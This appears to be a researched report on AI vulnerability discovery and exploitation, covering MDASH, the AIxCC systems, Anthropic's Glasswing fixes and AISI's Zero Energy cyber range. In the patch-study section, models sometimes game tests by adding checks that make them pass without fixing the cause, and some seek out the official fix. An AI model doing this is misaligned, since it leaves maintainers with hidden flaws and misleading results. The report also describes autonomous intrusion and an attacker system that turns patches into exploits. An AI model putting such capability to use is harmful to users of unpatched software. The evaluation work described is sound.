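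### From Team Atlanta to Microsoft

Several members of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft after winning AIxCC and built a system codenamed MDASH. On 12 May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* announced 16 Windows vulnerabilities that MDASH had helped the company's researchers find. Four were critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a machine over a network.

MDASH first indexes the code and analyses past changes to work out where an attacker might get in. More than 100 specialised agents then search for particular kinds of flaw. Other agents debate whether each suspected flaw is real and whether an attacker could reach it. The system then merges duplicates and, where it can, builds an input that triggers the flaw.

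The argument stage, in which one agent plays the developer and another the attacker, came from experience with human developers. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, a Georgia Tech professor from Team Atlanta who now leads a security lab at Microsoft, explains that developers often reject a report because the behaviour is intentional and documented. AIxCC had the same problem with Apache POI, where some of the contest's finds were invalid according to the project's documentation.

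Microsoft also tested MDASH on known flaws. The system found all 21 flaws planted in a sample driver, a program that lets Windows work with a device, and raised no false alarms. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models could not have seen it in training. MDASH also found 96% of 28 past flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another. These results are harder to interpret because Microsoft designed the specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, possibly including some of the same ones.

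### Trail of Bits and Theori

Trail of Bits, the AIxCC runner-up, is OpenAI's main partner in Patch the Planet, a programme that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reported in June that the company's engineers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 projects, found hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches. OpenAI has since turned to partners in the programme to handle many of the Linux flaws.

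The engineers used the model for much the same jobs as Google had. With repeated runs, it set up a fuzzing lab covering dozens of entry points in less than a day, a job Trail of Bits estimates would normally take at least several weeks. Another system did variant analysis, starting from old CVEs. The engineers also had the model write the connecting code that feeds the same input to different programs implementing the same protocol. If two programs respond differently, one of them may contain a bug, even if neither crashes.

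The models produced many false positives, so engineers still had to reproduce every finding, reassess its severity and remove duplicates before maintainers saw the results. Google's engineers also review CodeMender's patches for OSS-Fuzz.

Theori, which finished third, also seems to have helped find a major Linux vulnerability. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), made public on 29 April 2026, let ordinary users gain root access on every major Linux distribution. According to daily.dev's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, an AI tool called Xint Code found it in roughly an hour. Xint appears to be Theori's commercial product, but it is unclear how much of the tool comes from the AIxCC system or how much a person had narrowed the search beforehand.

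### Getting the contest systems to run again

All seven finalists released their systems as open source, but other people found them hard to use. Six months later, they were still "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). This is slightly too strong, since three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had written a guide to local installation.

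Much of the trouble came from the systems' dependence on the contest's cloud service, which no longer exists. Team Atlanta's system, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 virtual machines there and could not take on a new project without them. Each team had also built its own software for tracking model spending, rebuilding programs and testing patches. Because each system was built as a single unit, combining one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent required rewriting a large part of the code.

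OSS-CRS provides these shared services on an ordinary computer, where several CRSs can run side by side and exchange inputs and patches. It accepts any project in the OSS-Fuzz format, which more than 1,000 projects use, although someone still has to write a fuzz target for a project that lacks one. Moving three of ATLANTIS's bug-finding systems to OSS-CRS took between one and about four working days each. Most of the changes were to configuration and file handling, and the main search methods stayed the same.

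Chin and colleagues then ran the converted systems on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, with a day of computing and a $50 model budget for each run. The systems found ten new bugs, three of them high severity. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not responded to the other six.

OSS-CRS now belongs to a working group at OpenSSF, together with FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system. Woeste gives more recent totals:

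- Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP.
- FuzzingBrain has found 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43.
- 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 zero-days in other programs.

### Is it the model or the system around it?

Microsoft concluded from MDASH that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". Here "harness" means all the software around the model, not a fuzz target.

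Microsoft's main evidence for MDASH is its score on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known flaws from OSS-Fuzz projects. MDASH reproduced 88.45% of them using publicly available models, about five percentage points more than the next entry. But each task included a description of the flaw, so the benchmark tested how well MDASH could reproduce flaws more than how well it could find them. Microsoft also did not report how the same models performed without MDASH.

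Microsoft argues that a single model would miss some of the Windows flaws because the evidence is spread across several files. One flaw involved six files, and the best clue was that another file handled the same situation correctly. This is a good argument against giving a model one function at a time, but a weaker one against Claude Code, which can open any file.

Others have also succeeded with elaborate systems. *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes* describes a "grossly overengineered" team of agents that found more than 20 CVEs, including two in ksmbd, the component where o3 had found a flaw. But the models had improved since then, so the extra agents may not fully explain the results. Pancake credits Anthropic's private scanning system as well as Mythos, because the system built radare2 with AddressSanitizer, produced crashing inputs and verified the findings.

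The case for the model is based on comparisons in which a stronger model did better at the same task, including on *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits.

| Task | Weaker result | Stronger result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model found Heelan's known flaw, out of 100 | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 3 | o3: 8 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 | Mythos Preview: 181 |
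| Working exploits on ExploitGym | GPT-5.5: 120 | Mythos Preview: 157 |
| Linux flaws with root exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026: 166 | OpenAI's October 2026 run: 948 |

The July and October Linux runs are hard to compare directly, because the October run cost 2.4 times as much and OpenAI may have improved the pipeline in between. Still, the cost per exploitable flaw fell from about $3,100 to $1,279, even though the kernel had received three more months of fixes.

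Three of the four rows also measure exploitation, and models can differ much more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. When Carlini and colleagues ran their models on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, Mythos Preview caused roughly two to four times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6. It wrote about 90 times as many Firefox exploits. A company that counts only exploitable flaws will therefore see a bigger jump from a new model than one that counts every crash.

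Kim gives the model a larger role than Microsoft's slogan suggests. In the Microsoft interview, Kim says a general-purpose agent catches more than half of MDASH's bugs. These tend to be the shallower ones, and Kim thinks the specialist agents find flaws that the general one would miss. Kim also thinks it helps to give each agent a narrow task, because a model gets distracted when it has to look for too many kinds of flaw at once.

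Few tests have kept the model the same while changing the system around it. In one from 2024, Naptime's tools greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on Meta's tests. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best. These results are compatible because Naptime gave the model basic abilities it had lacked, such as running the program, while the 2026 paper compared ways of organising the search.

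All of the larger efforts give the model those basic abilities and some way of checking its answers. Heelan's experiment had neither, which largely explains the 50 false reports for each real one. It is unclear whether 100 specialised agents find more than the same models would with Anthropic's one-paragraph prompt and the same budget. Each company has a commercial reason to prefer its own answer to that question, since Microsoft is offering customers a system that works with other companies' models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models.

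## How far do these findings support the public picture of AI's cyber capabilities?

Official reports are right that AI has become much better at finding software flaws, although the most prominent one misreports the AIxCC result. AI models can now also break into a defended test network without human help. It is much less clear that finding these flaws has made software safer. Only about an eighth of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's latest count have confirmed fixes, and attackers have begun using AI to turn published fixes into new attacks.

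### The 77% figure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, credits "one AI system" with finding 77% of the vulnerabilities that AIxCC's organisers planted. The 77% is DARPA's original figure for all seven finalists combined, since corrected to 86%. The runner-up alone found 44%.

The error grew as others repeated it. The press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentioned an AI agent that had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* (2026) attributed this ranking to AIxCC, and so described a single agent that had found 77% of the flaws and beaten most of more than 400 mostly human teams. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest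 AI risk review* also combined the 77% figure and the ranking into one result. But only seven teams competed in the AIxCC final, all with automated systems, so the ranking must come from a different contest.

The Safety Report concludes only that evaluations and competitions suggest AI's cyber capabilities have improved, a claim modest enough to hold despite the mistake. The report also warns that tests can overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data, and understate it if the testers fail to bring out what the model can do.

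The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, draws a different lesson in its testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*. It treats the SQLite flaw that an AIxCC system found and patched in 2024 as an early point on a trend, and argues that today's models are about as capable as one would have expected. A single find is weak evidence for a trend because it doesn't show how often the system would succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured a trend more directly, using the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In spring 2026 it found that this length was doubling faster than before and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

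Government bodies have also repeated the companies' own numbers. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre states as fact that Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. When Anthropic first made this claim, it inferred the severity of most of the vulnerabilities from a sample of 198. Judging by later reviews, the count seems about right, but the severity is harder to confirm.

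AIxCC's 54 out of 63 is a success rate, but only for flaws about as difficult as those in the competition. Anthropic and OpenAI chose which software to search, and the total number of flaws in it is unknown, so their counts show that AI can find many flaws but not what share it misses. None of these results shows whether a model could get from one flaw to control of a whole company network.

### Zero Energy

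AISI tests that ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. In the earlier ranges, experts arranged vulnerabilities in a chain for the model to discover. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and had completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

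On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range with no planted route. The range simulates a sensitive commercial research company with office, management and research networks, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the defences. A model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and had to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research network.

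The table uses the figures in Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. The "five hours" in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is presumably the length of the fastest run.

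According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is stronger evidence of attacking ability than any bug count. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is also much clearer than the comparisons between models in the companies' own reports, because all three models faced the same network.

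However, the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Real companies misconfigure routers too, but the result doesn't show that the models could have beaten the defences as designed. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored login details but didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked recent security updates, and although the machines ran automatic protection, nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts.

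That last gap matters because GPT-6 Astra may be weaker at hiding from defenders. The security company Irregular tested the model separately and, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gave it 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. AISI also described Zero Energy as hardened, so the two testers evidently use the word differently.

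*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls for tests against active human defenders. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, but the simpler settings have become too easy. AISI's numbers could also be too low in some respects. AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could each improve the results.

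### AI's mark on the public catalogue

AI's effect on vulnerability discovery is visible outside the companies' announcements. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of both, as well as the kinds of flaws people find. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that flaws found with AI were more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

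This counts against the suspicion that AI mostly finds trivial bugs. But it may partly reflect what people choose to search and report. A company that searches network-facing code first, or reports its most severe findings first, will produce the same pattern even if its AI finds just as many minor flaws.

Anthropic's finds make up a very small share of the flaws added to the public catalogue in 2026. The catalogue had gained 93,450 CVEs by early November, and VulnCheck, a security firm that sells data on the flaws that attackers use, traced 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

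The combined effect of AI tools is clearer in the Linux kernel, where the number of CVEs per release has roughly quadrupled. TechSpot reports that such tools caught most of the flaws in recent releases. But the number of CVEs is a poor measure of danger, since the vast majority of the kernel's are low priority or affect obsolete code. The kernel's developers responded to some of these reports by deleting old drivers and an entire subsystem for ISDN, an old telephone technology. This removed dozens of CVEs, along with any flaws not yet discovered in that code.

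### 217 fixes

The sharpest criticism of the companies' numbers also comes from VulnCheck, which examined the public ledger where Anthropic tracks its findings in open-source software. On 2 November the ledger held 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

VulnCheck called the low number of fixes "a staggering failure", but comparing the 217 fixed with all 37,966 findings is misleading, because most had not yet reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had explained in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates found by then. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 had been fixed and another 4,866 reported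 to maintainers. By this more useful comparison, the share fixed is about 4%, instead of 0.6%.

Even 4% was probably too low. The 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic are twice as many as the ledger's fixes, and Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. By the end of November the company counted 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, of which 629, or about 12%, were confirmed as patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of the increase since 2 November could be earlier fixes that were recorded late. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the review against Anthropic's data, adds that the ledger leaves out vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

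VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real, because the ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The withdrawn findings do raise a question about that figure, but a duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else reported first. The increase in duplicates, from two in September, is worrying because it means other people are now finding many of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, and some of those people may be attackers.

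VulnCheck knows of only two of the 442 CVEs that attackers have exploited. It takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, but the low number could equally mean that maintainers fixed them in time, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

Repairs go much faster when the people searching for flaws also control the code. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how teams from nine government departments scanned their public code with AI and produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model use. The departments already knew of some, but they fixed every critical or high-risk flaw they judged exploitable. Open-source maintainers don't have comparable staff to make repairs.

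### What maintainers object to

One complaint, from curl's maintainers, was about reports that nobody had confirmed. Chin and colleagues recount that the project closed its bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Many of those submissions would have earned nothing under AIxCC's rules.

The quality of AI reports has since improved, but the curl project still rejects many of them. Of the 34 published reports on curl from Anthropic's new scanning service, the project has confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, decided that 19 are not vulnerabilities, and not yet assessed the other nine. By contrast, radare2's maintainer saw no false positives from the same service. The most likely explanation is that radare2's maintainer was checking whether each bug was real, while curl was checking whether it was a security problem, and not every real bug is.

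FFmpeg's maintainers accepted that Google's bug reports were valid but objected that Google supplied no patches, and called the reports "CVE slop". If Google can afford to search a volunteer project's code with AI, it can presumably afford to help fix it. Google has since partly met this objection by attaching CodeMender's patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports. But not every flaw it reports comes with a patch, and maintainers still have to decide whether each patch is right.

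The volume of reports burdens maintainers even when the reports are good. Linux kernel maintainers received two or three security reports a week two years ago and now receive five to ten a day. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

### Can AI write the patches too?

An obvious answer is to have AI fix the flaws too. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 2026 study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet from the password-manager company 1Password, tested how well this works. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious flaws in open-source software, including Copy Fail, the Linux vulnerability from April. All six had become public so recently that the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training.

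The researchers gave a model one attempt at a patch in some runs, and in others let it check its work and try again, or explore the code freely. They also varied the instructions, and sometimes gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, as a hurried developer might. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without breaking anything else.

Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a check that made the tests pass without removing the cause. Experts had found the same kinds of mistake in patches from the time of AIxCC. Some models also tried to look up the official fix, and the researchers excluded those runs from the success rate.

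The study is better evidence that these mistakes still happen than of how often they happen. Six flaws is a small sample, and the researchers chose ones whose official fixes were complicated. The overall rate also includes runs with deliberately poor instructions. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and people examined the disagreements. An error both models missed could therefore have gone unnoticed. Both models are also now out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than ChatGPT 5.5, failed every run on the Zero Energy range, while its successors passed every run they completed. Patching may have improved as quickly, but the range doesn't test patching.

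Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause harm or hide a flaw than to fix it. Their six difficult cases don't support so broad a conclusion. They also advise keeping an engineer who knows the code in charge, as Google and OpenAI already do.

### Who gains more?

AI may favour defenders because they can search their own code before anyone else does and fix the vulnerabilities they find. They often have better access to the source code, and companies can give them the strongest models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC add that AI can help defenders detect and respond to intruders, which the bug counts don't measure.

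A head start from early access may not last long. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards, were about four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. In a joint US–UK test described by NIST, the US standards institute, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. A commentary from RUSI, the British defence think tank, argues that once both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills or insider access.

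Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers, because a faulty patch can break a hospital's software, while an attacker can discard an exploit that fails. The Safety Report adds that organisations in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI security tools because there are no agreed standards for checking the tools' quality, a problem that doesn't slow attackers.

The best evidence about attackers came in November 2026. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's threat intelligence group found on an attacker's exposed server alongside stolen data. Whenever the developers of popular web applications announced a patch, the system compared the old and new code to work out what they had fixed. It then wrote an attack for the flaw and ran it without a person's approval. Two months earlier, Google had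 seen no fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets. The Safety Report had also found no reported case of a general-purpose AI carrying out a complete attack alone, so that finding now needs updating.

Big Sleep examines code changes to find flaws that a fix left behind. Attackers can do much the same, and their job is easier because the fix itself points to a flaw that still works against everyone who has not installed the update. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than searching for zero-days. If so, a large part of the defenders' success also helps attackers, because each of the thousands of fixes that AI companies are asking for will show where the flaw was.

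Defenders already have little time to install updates. Attackers had been exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers since late August. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. However, fully autonomous attacks are easier to detect because they are noisy and leave a trail.

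Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period in January 2027 for high- and critical-severity flaws, a third of the time Google gives vendors. A shorter period makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws independently. But it gives maintainers less time to work through their backlog, and the details will become public whether or not users have installed the fix.
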